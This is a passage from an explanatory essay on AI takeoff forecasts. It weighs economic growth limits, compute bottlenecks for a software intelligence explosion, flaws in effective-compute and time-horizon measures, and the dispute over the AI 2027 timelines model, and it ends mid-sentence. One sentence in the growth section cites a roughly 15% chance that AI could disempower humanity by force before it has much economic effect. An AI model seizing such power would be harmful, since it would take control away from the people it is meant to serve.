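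Output could still surge under a sixfold cap. A sixfold rise over ten years would mean growth of about 20% a year, not counting the effect of any new machinery that people or AI built during that time. Without new machinery, the surge would end once output reached the cap. Continued growth would depend on how fast the economy could build factories, power plants, robots and the machines that make them.

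### Why growth could lag behind capability

Davidson estimates that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He expects actual use to spread more slowly. If developers manage to make AI safe and controllable, he expects around ten years between its use in 20% of economic tasks and its use in more than 95%, though he holds this view only weakly. He expects much shorter delays in the companies that develop AI, where use would closely follow capability.

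GATE omits most of these delays. *On not feeling the AGI*, a commentary on AI news, criticizes it for leaving out regulatory, legal and social obstacles, because these may largely determine what happens unless takeoff is very fast. The model does make it expensive to expand the supply of chips and machinery quickly. But once AI can do a task and the chips are available, companies in the model can automate it without negotiating with a union or waiting for a license.

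Even companies that adopt AI quickly may not produce more at first. Employees spend time reorganizing their work, training one another and preparing data, which the statistics mostly don't count as investment. Measured productivity can therefore lag before it rises, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Fradkin suggested that this uncounted investment in AI might already be under way and might show up in GDP five or ten years later.

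Conversely, AI could take power by force before it has had much economic effect, and growth might then give little warning. Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI becomes able to disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy.

The weak links that hold back growth could also make AI more dangerous. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a chain fails if any one link breaks. AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might do little for GDP, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

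### Has growth started to accelerate?

The forecasts are far enough apart that economic data should eventually rule some of them out:

| Forecast | Growth per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, default run | 23% | 2027 |
| Jones and Tonetti, AI makes the whole economy like the computer industry | 13% | 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | at least 30% | 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, AI continues the historical pattern | 2.5% | 2075 |

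GATE's forecast is for the world, while Jones and Tonetti's model is based on the United States.

By 2026 AI was already affecting US growth, but part of the effect came from supplying chips. Epoch AI's research collection *Economic impact of AI* includes an August 2026 estimate that official statistics understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points. The statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, because it designs its chips there but has other firms manufacture them. The gap could widen to 2 points by 2028.

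Correcting the official figures by 0.3 points would not reveal a hidden surge. Nor would it show much about automation, since chip sales count toward GDP whether or not the chips later replace any workers. In GATE, too, investment in computing power rises long before AI produces much. High spending on chips is therefore as consistent with investors having been too optimistic as it is with a later surge.

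A survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, also from August 2026, gives more direct evidence that AI has begun to take over work. In the survey of 1,106 employed adults, one in five US workers said AI now does tasks they used to give to a coworker or contractor. But the survey does not show how large those tasks are, or whether the coworkers went on to produce something else.

Several economists expect AI to have only a small effect on growth for now. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes a recent article in which Jones accepts that AI will keep improving rapidly but expects it to contribute only modestly to growth in the medium term. Jones and Tonetti cite two earlier estimates for the next decade. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and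 Simon Bunel raised this to 0.7 points by changing some of his assumptions.

Official figures leave out 0.3 percentage points of growth from a single company, so they can hardly distinguish between these two estimates. GDP and productivity are different measures, but this omission is several times the effect Acemoglu predicted. A surge in growth to 10% or 20% a year would be obvious even in flawed statistics.

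## Would limited computing power for experiments prevent a fast takeoff?

A shortage of computing power for experiments could keep takeoff slow even after AI can replace every researcher. AI companies learn which ideas work mainly by testing them, and the tests run on scarce chips. A million automated researchers sharing those chips might spend most of their time waiting to run tests. The ASARA and SAR thresholds depend on whether AI can replace researchers, so a company could reach them and still progress only somewhat faster than before.

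Careful planning would get more out of each chip, but only up to a point. After that, ideas keep getting harder to find and each improvement takes more experiments, so progress on a fixed stock of chips slows. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion and tries to answer it.

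*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for running experiments, running AI researchers, and training the next model. A company could run short of compute for any of these uses.

### What 100 times as much labor would achieve

The effect of extra labor depends on how well it can make up for missing compute. Davidson's note uses the CES formula, with compute in the place that economists usually give to machinery. If C is compute, L is research labor and both have equal weight, then

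research speed = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1 / (1 − ρ). Above 1, labor and compute replace each other easily. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds back the other. Suppose labor increases 100-fold while compute stays the same:

| How well labor replaces compute | ρ | σ | Speed-up from 100 times the labor | Speed-up from unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
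| Easily | 0.5 | 2 | 30 times | no limit |
| Partly | 0 | 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| Slightly less well | −0.2 | 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| As in US manufacturing | −0.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| Hardly at all | −1 | 0.5 | just under 2 times | 2 times |

The manufacturing figure comes from a 2014 estimate for labor and machinery. Epoch AI used it to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

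Even when ρ is negative, the maximum speed can be very high. At a ρ of −0.1, it is about 1,000 times the present speed, and other limits would probably matter first.

### When a shortage of compute rules out an explosion

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress would keep accelerating on fixed chips. Put in terms of r, the returns to software research, there are three cases:

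- If σ is above 1, r only has to be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's share of research has to be above 1. With a share of one-half, r must be above 2, and with a share of one-third, it must be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, no ordinary value of r is enough. Progress explodes only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider the exception in the last case fairly implausible, because it would mean that a human team of constant size could cause an explosion without help from AI.

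These conditions describe what happens in the long run. A σ slightly below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but progress could still become dozens of times faster before it levels off.

### What the takeoff models assume

According to the AI Futures Project, GATE and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model both treat compute for experiments as an input to AI research. Davidson writes in his 2025 note that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He adds that his work with Eth in effect assumed a value of 0, which is probably a bit too high.

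The AI Futures Model treats labor and compute as slight complements, with a median ρ of about −0.15. With unlimited coding labor, the forecasters' 90% interval for research speed is wide, from 2 to about 200 times normal. The model accounts for research taste separately, as a multiplier on this speed, so better choices of experiment can raise progress above the maximum from coding alone.

Thomas Kwa's simpler model for METR gives labor and compute fixed exponents, which is equivalent to setting ρ to zero. Lifland told Kwa that he rejected this form because it implies that infinite compute would produce infinite progress, even if the number of people stayed the same. Kwa thinks this is less absurd than it sounds, because developers with infinite compute could reach superintelligence in days or weeks and then discover in months what would take people billions of years with current compute.

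Kwa also argues that the choice matters little over the period he models, in which the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold. The formula above gives similar results at the low end of that range. With equal weights, a tenfold rise in labor speeds up research 3.2 times if ρ is 0 and 2.9 times if ρ is −0.15. The gap is wider for a 100-fold rise, which speeds up research 10 times and 6.8 times, respectively.

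The weight on labor can matter more than ρ. Kwa's exponent for labor is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so 100 times the labor alone makes research only 1.6 to 5 times faster. His model has no maximum speed, but over this range extra labor speeds up research less in his model than it would in the AI Futures Project's form with equal weights. His forecast hardly changes with labor's share because he expects the number of chips to multiply as well.

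### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research they want to do. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company should increase its compute per employee by a factor of 2^σ. The estimated σ was 2.58, so each doubling went with about six times as much research compute per employee. By this measure, labor and compute are close substitutes, and an explosion with a fixed supply of chips is plausible.

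Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Compute had become much cheaper per unit, but near-frontier experiments had become more expensive because the models had grown so quickly. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

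The contrast persists in most of the checks:

| Data | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices adjusted | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results of all these checks qualitatively similar. But the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, so even the raw-compute version can point to complements, though the small difference from 1 could be chance. They also predicted each company's wages from local wages for skilled workers, in case something else had raised both pay and compute use, but this changed the results little.

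The main weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. They also had to estimate many of the wages from sources such as job postings, and their staff counts include people who do no research.

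Because the ratio is fixed, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu concede that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong". The fixed ratio also puts the same training figures on both sides of their second equation, where they cancel out, so the estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices at a given size of training run. It therefore gives almost no evidence about whether good researchers can make up for missing experiments.

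The first estimate has a related problem. It measures how fast training compute per employee grew as chips got cheaper, but companies also scaled up because they had discovered that larger models worked better. This second reason would make labor and compute look like closer substitutes than they are.

### Newer evidence

Whitfill has since pointed out that σ might not stay constant. If it started above 1 and later fell below it, AI progress could take off for a while and then fizzle. He also cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Compute then accounts for

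1,000 / 1,700 ≈ 59%

of the cost of research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use a range of 59% to 75% for this share, and their central value of two-thirds is the reason their estimates of r fall by two-thirds when compute is fixed. The calculation assumes that σ is 1, however, so it can't help to determine σ.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the question open. It acknowledges that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to labor, but leaves such compute out of its model.

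Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 is not clear evidence against a major compute bottleneck, because the company's research compute was not fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but compute for experiments is separate.

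Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose software is improving 2.5 times as fast as before. If only labor changed, AI must have multiplied it by

2.5^(1/0.55) ≈ 5.3.

If research compute grew in the same proportion as labor, each would have needed to grow only 2.5-fold. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. That would make Anthropic's acceleration weaker evidence of what AI labor can do alone. However, the argument infers compute growth from the company's incentives, and chips may have been too scarce for it to act on them.

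### Can researchers get by with fewer chips?

Davidson's reply is largely that estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy don't apply. They come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could raise it by several orders of magnitude. They also cover increases in the number of workers, but not in how smart workers are or how fast they think. The estimates imply a maximum speed-up of between 2 and 100 times. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and has doubts about anything below 30.

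The history of AI gives some support to this. A comment on the forum version of the note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, estimates that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and human labor by only three or four. If labor grew by 3.5 orders of magnitude, ρ was −0.4, and compute and labor had equal weights at the start, the last thousandfold increase in compute would have made research only about 1.7 times faster. Such a small gain is hard to reconcile with how much companies were willing to pay for chips, unless they had been extremely short of compute to begin with.

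The same comment uses an example to explain why the starting point matters so much. If AI companies had their present staff but their only computer were one person with an abacus, someone applying the formula could conclude that modern chips would make research only about four times faster. The formula gives a low maximum speedup from any starting point, so that maximum is meaningful only if labor and compute are in balance today.

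#### Smaller experiments

When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. So the number of experiments can grow during a software explosion even if the number of chips stays fixed.

A skeptic can respond that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that these get larger as AI improves. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of compute. If near-frontier experiments had been the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

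Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* casts doubt on that answer. Much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more at larger scales. If so, companies obtained those gains by building bigger models and could not expect the same gains from a fixed stock of chips. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* also treats whether the key advances carry over from small models to large ones as a crux.

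Even if small experiments are informative, they may raise the maximum speed of progress only once. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, researchers who can learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run 1,000 times as many, which raises that maximum 1,000-fold. For progress to keep accelerating beyond the new maximum, AI would have to learn from smaller and smaller experiments.

#### Better choice of experiments

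Better researchers get more from the same chips. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times. AI could also stop unpromising experiments early and find waste in every part of the process.

This is the most convincing of the replies because it doesn't depend on the value of ρ. But it assumes that AI will acquire excellent judgment, which researchers develop partly by seeing how experiments turn out. If experiments are scarce, AI could also be slow to develop that judgment.

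ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, divides this judgment into two skills. One is knowing which small-scale results will carry over to large models, and AI can practice it because each test gives an answer. The other is knowing whether a better score on some measure is worth anything in practice, which is much harder to check. If both improve as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, ronbodkin's model gives June 2027 for TED-AI. If the second skill improves only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029.

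#### Research that needs less compute

Some improvements, such as better tools built around an existing model, need few experiments. Davidson argues that a company needs only one approach that works, and would choose whichever is least limited by compute. He notes that estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually find ways to use plentiful labor. This adjustment normally takes years, but he thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks.

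Even with ρ at zero, Davidson believes that returns to software research would be comfortably high enough for an explosion, while all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates at that ρ fall below the threshold for one. They differ over how much weight compute has and how much r would rise with smarter AI.

Davidson also says that any ρ between −0.2 and 0 gives similar results until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude, but the results seem to diverge sooner. In his formula, a thousandfold increase in labor makes research 32 times faster if ρ is 0, but only 10 times faster if it is −0.2. A 100,000-fold increase makes research 316 and 20 times faster, respectively.

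Overall, he gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without any new chips.

A takeoff in which companies keep adding chips is less vulnerable to this objection. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, consider capping research on AI capabilities at 15% of a company's compute. The company in their example starts at 64%, so the cap would cut its compute for this research by more than a factor of four. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. If that is right, a severe shortage of compute for experiments would substantially delay a fast takeoff but not prevent it.

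### Could experiments settle the question?

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much innovation each group achieves. Unlike Whitfill and Wu's method, this would separate the effect of compute from everything else that changed as AI companies grew. They also suggest developing algorithms in small training runs and testing whether they still help in large ones.

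They don't expect experiments to settle the question completely. Testing an idea at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organizations have. The results would also need to be extrapolated a long way, because a trial might compare researchers with ten times more or less compute than usual, while full automation could change the ratio of labor to compute by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Such a trial would also test human researchers, and no one can directly test how well AI does research with limited compute until AI does most of the research.

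### The time that training takes

Some delays would remain even with plenty of compute, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones and a large workforce needs ways to divide and combine its work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that this coordination has usually kept up with the growth of research, but might not if automation made research grow very quickly.

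A better algorithm can improve the AI systems doing the research only after a company has used it to train a new model. If a training run takes four months, a company can complete only three in a row each year, however fast its research is.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms also allow shorter training runs. Suppose efficiency improves 16-fold. A company could use a factor of four to cut the run from four months to one, and the remaining factor of four to make the model more capable. Progress can then keep accelerating, but each generation improves less than it would have with a full-length run. Companies can also improve a model through fine-tuning or better tools without training a new one from scratch.

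In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added this delay to its model by simulating the leading system's training run. Lifland and colleagues wrote that this made takeoff "somewhat slower". The fastest takeoffs changed most, because a few months of training make a much larger difference to a six-month takeoff than to a ten-year one.

Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using each new model for research illustrates how such delays add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that in the updated model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. Each total delay is only two to three times as long as a single wait because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Longer training runs would have a similar effect as long as the older model remained useful and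 enough chips were left to run it.

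## How well do the models' measurements and forecasts hold up?

Takeoff models need a number for how capable AI is. Davidson's model and GATE use effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can do, while the AI Futures Model at first relied on time horizon. Each of these measures has serious problems. By late 2026, there was also more than three years of evidence to test the models' earliest forecasts.

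### Does AI capability follow a single scale?

In Davidson's model, the effective compute used to train an AI determines which tasks it can do. The user enters the compute needed for AGI and the effective FLOP gap. The code then uses those two numbers to calculate the compute required for every other share of tasks, which can produce strange results.

Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but still agrees with him about AI that can do 20% of tasks. AGI then takes 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^36, and the gap widens from 4 orders of magnitude to 7. The code produces these requirements:

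| Share of tasks AI can do | Davidson's best guess | With harder AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^30.6 FLOP | 10^29.5 FLOP |
| 10% | 10^31.1 FLOP | 10^30.5 FLOP |
| 20% | 10^32 FLOP | 10^32 FLOP |
| 50% | 10^33.7 FLOP | 10^35 FLOP |
| 100% | 10^36 FLOP | 10^39 FLOP |

The 5% level now requires about one-twelfth as much compute, although the user learned nothing new about easy tasks. Investors in the model therefore start ramping up AI spending about 2.5 years sooner.

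Davidson links the two ends of the scale, reasoning that if tasks lie close together above the 20% level, they probably do below it too. That is sensible as a general rule, but not when there is a specific reason to think that only the hardest tasks are harder than assumed. If the requirements below 20% stay fixed, wake-up doesn't move, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6.

The code also handles breakthroughs badly. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP, and a new reasoning technique then lets it do the rest with almost no extra training. In Davidson's code, closing the gap this way raises the requirements for the early tasks, which delays wake-up by three years. As a result, AGI comes only a little over a year sooner, rather than the 3.4 years sooner it would come if those requirements stayed fixed.

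Even the model's conclusion that a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner depends on changing one input at a time. The same obstacle could affect several inputs. If AI is hard to fit into existing work, the gap may be wider, and AI may also be a poorer substitute for human researchers and too expensive to run for long on each problem. With all three changes and the same compute requirement for AGI, the model can give a slower takeoff and a later AGI.

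### Algorithms that work better at large scale

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by a single number for the efficiency of algorithms. This assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the gains from much past progress varied with scale.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without various improvements. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. The total gain was still less than 100-fold after including published estimates for better data and other changes they could not test.

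They then compared two network designs at different sizes. LSTMs were the standard design for language before 2017, and Transformers have since replaced them. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the switch to Transformers was worth a factor of 352. A better way of dividing compute between model size and data was worth another 3.7. These two changes account for

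ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 88%

of the total 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

The study extrapolates a long way, because its largest models had only about 29 million parameters. It also left out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023, so the result may not describe the methods that now drive most progress. But the result raises a problem for any takeoff model that uses effective compute, because the growth rate of efficiency depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. In one example, a series of increasingly large Transformers improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with a slightly simpler Transformer, the same series is always twice as efficient, so its growth rate is zero. Davidson measures future growth against 2020 algorithms, so past growth measured against the networks of 2012 is a poor guide to it.

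*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme formula to show what this could mean for a software intelligence explosion. If A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, then

capability = min(A, T) × T.

Suppose T is 100 and A is 50, so capability is 5,000. If automated researchers make the algorithms ten times better, A rises to 500, but capability only doubles to 10,000 because the company doesn't have enough compute to benefit from the rest of the improvement. Under the usual formula, A × T, capability would rise tenfold.

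The paper also suggests a more hopeful explanation of the same history. Developers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. Researchers with a fixed supply of compute might look for different algorithms and find them. Past data can't show which explanation is right, because compute grew throughout the period.

The rate of software progress is uncertain for other reasons too. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind existing estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten. Almost every calculation of takeoff time uses this rate, including that of r.

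### Data and new methods

Better data may explain much of what modelers count as better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han used small experiments to test changes made between 2019 and 2025. They compared the original GPT-2 model recipe with OLMo-2's newer one, and an early collection of web pages with a much larger and more carefully filtered one. Better data improved training efficiency more than better model recipes did. Patel and Han consider it naive to conclude that the work on models was unimportant, but the result is a problem for takeoff models, which don't treat data separately.

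The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. In December 2025, Lifland thought that modeling data properly would probably lengthen timelines a little, which was one reason he chose a later date than the model's.

Data could be a bigger problem after AI research is automated. A million automated researchers can write new algorithms, but they may lack records of how people do other jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that collecting the millions of examples AI would need from each job could take years or decades. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating. The delay could still be much longer for AGI in Davidson's sense than for ASARA, because AI companies produce a lot of data about AI research themselves.

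New methods are even harder to represent in a model. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch to Transformers alone accounts for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. If future progress also depends on rare discoveries, takeoff could stall for years or finish very quickly, and a smooth growth rate would be wrong in both cases. Researchers might also overlook such a discovery at first because it could seem unremarkable in small experiments.

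### Can researchers count the tasks that AI has automated?

Davidson's fixed list of tasks leaves out any new work that automation creates. He suggests that the compute requirement for AGI should cover that work too.

To set this input, the user would have to guess how long takeoff lasts before using the model to calculate it. If takeoff lasts two years, few new kinds of work will appear, and the original list will do. If it lasts 20 years, AGI may have to do many jobs that don't exist yet, which could require much more compute.

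Counting automated work is also misleading when AI changes how much of it gets done. By one estimate, AI was already writing more than 70% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, but most of that code had little value. If AI had taken over 70% of the coding that people used to do, the cautious formula for partial automation would make coding at least

1 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 times

as fast. But if most of the code was for extra tools and tests that nobody would have written by hand, the speedup could be much smaller.

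A better list of tasks would help. Economists often use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. For example, one task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore divides the work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks in six categories. One category covers operations, including watching training runs for faults, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping AI services available to customers.

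Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts under close direction, and at 4 it does most of the task while a person supervises. In Davidson's model, AI can either do a task or not, so converting the ratings into his percentage would require deciding whether a 4 counts as automated.

The percentage also depends on how finely the list divides the work. Suppose AI has automated five of ten tasks, or 50%. If someone splits one of the remaining tasks into six smaller ones, AI has automated five of 15, or 33%, although the AI has not changed. Weighting tasks by value solves this, but only if someone can estimate the value of each small part of AI research.

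Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective and the list as a first attempt. It also warns that some human tasks, such as writing a memo on the main results, might be unnecessary for AI systems that can share information in other ways. AI might even make progress through methods that hardly resemble human research, and a list of human tasks would then miss the most important changes. The list is most useful for checking what a benchmark covers. METR's time-horizon tests, for instance, include few of the complexities of running several projects at once with no clear measure of success.

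### Why time horizon doesn't show when AI can do everything

An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would seem to need an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. For example, a horizon that starts at 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months will eventually be centuries long but still finite.

The *AI 2027* forecasters gave about 40% to 45% probability to a curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

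4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal points out that the starting horizon doesn't appear in this sum. So under the model, even an AI that could only manage nanosecond-long tasks would reach an infinite horizon in 45 months.

The 10% figure matters enormously. Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes and a superhuman coder needs ten years, which was Lifland's guess. At 2,000 working hours a year, that takes about 16.3 doublings. Leaving out any help from AI, the time required is:

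| Change in the length of each doubling | Time to a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% shorter than the last | 1.8 years |
| 10% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 5% shorter | 4.2 years |
| No change | 6.1 years |
| 10% longer | 14 years |

The original model included no uncertainty about the 10% figure. The AI Futures Model replaced it with a range, but changing this parameter alone can still move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa of METR suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the right value.

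METR's 80% time horizon depends on how often an AI succeeds, not on whether it does better than people. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so an AI could beat them at every task length and still have a finite horizon. This weakens the argument that the trend must reach infinity.

The forecasters also argue, without relying on infinity, that long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, and that AI can reuse these skills. If so, going from a thousand-year task to a two-thousand-year task should take less new skill than going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task. titotal is unconvinced, partly because AI has far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from than of short ones. Neither side has measured how much harder one doubling is than another.

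The same AI can also have very different horizons for different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the horizon for software tasks with easily checked results at a month or more in March 2026, at a 50% success rate. METR's 80% horizon for its own set of tasks reached about three hours the following month. The difference in success rates explains only part of this gap. Anyone who extrapolates one of these horizons to make a forecast has to assume that AI research consists mostly of the kind of task used to measure it.

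The measurements may also become too expensive to continue, because longer tasks cost far more to design and to test on people. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR might have more or less given up on the measurements by 2027. If that happened, researchers couldn't tell whether the trend was accelerating when it mattered most.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

titotal's other criticisms concern how well the *AI 2027* timelines model matched data. Run backward, it implied that AI had made progress about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, had estimated an effect of only 3% to 30%. The forecasters had also fitted a curve to results from RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but their simulation used dates they had chosen by judgment. And a graph they had shared widely as their prediction did not come from the model at all.

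The strongest part of the critique shows how little the data could rule out. METR had only 11 data points at the time. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, if one accepts plausible reasons for ignoring some of the points:

| Assumption | Date for Jurkovic's threshold (six weeks) | Date for Lifland's threshold (ten years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
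| The *AI 2027* curve, including help from AI | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | never | never |

titotal did not endorse any of them. The two fastest curves have since failed, because a horizon of three hours in April 2026 was nowhere near six weeks. The others are still possible.

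In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters agreed about the six curves and blamed a programming error for the poor match with the past. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Fixing the programming error pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. Together, corrections from titotal, another critic named Peter Johnson, and the forecasters themselves moved the date in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

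But the forecasters still defended the faster-than-exponential curve, and said they should have given it more weight. They also rejected the view that people shouldn't base major decisions on a model like theirs. They argued that the alternative is intuition alone, and that people who ignore AGI when choosing a career are in effect assuming it is far away. They compared their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody expects them to predict a war precisely.

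This is a fair defense of making models, but a weaker one of giving much weight to any particular date. A correction that moves the median by more than two years shows that the original figure was much less reliable than it looked. titotal also argues that adding parameters can make a model worse when there is so little data to test them against. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and most of the important ones still depend on judgment.

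### How the forecasts compare with events

Davidson's model originally put AGI at around 2040 with his preferred settings, but computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he expected. According to the AI Futures Project, the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated inputs, while GATE's median settings give 2034. New data therefore moved Davidson's forecast by about a decade without any change to his equations. The update did not test those equations, which describe what happens as AI takes over more work.

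Older forecasts that compared computers with the brain have a mixed record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, writing around 2000, predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record for the method, although Moravec's first date was clearly wrong.

*AI 2027* made more detailed predictions, which its authors graded in February 2026. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported large differences between measures:

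| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The coding score had started at 72%, so it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the mistaken graph that titotal had criticized.

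The overall grade also depends on how one averages the results. Averages over categories of predictions ranged from 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the category averages were more informative. By July, newer data had raised their preliminary estimate to 75%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecasters put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This calculation assumes that reality lags equally at every stage. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues estimated that acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. That figure relies on METR's central estimate for Anthropic. With the lowest value that METR said would not surprise it, the same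 method gives an acceleration of only

1.3^0.8 ≈ 1.2,

which is no higher than the forecasters' figure for May.

Most other forecasters expected slower progress than *AI 2027*, and they were further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened:

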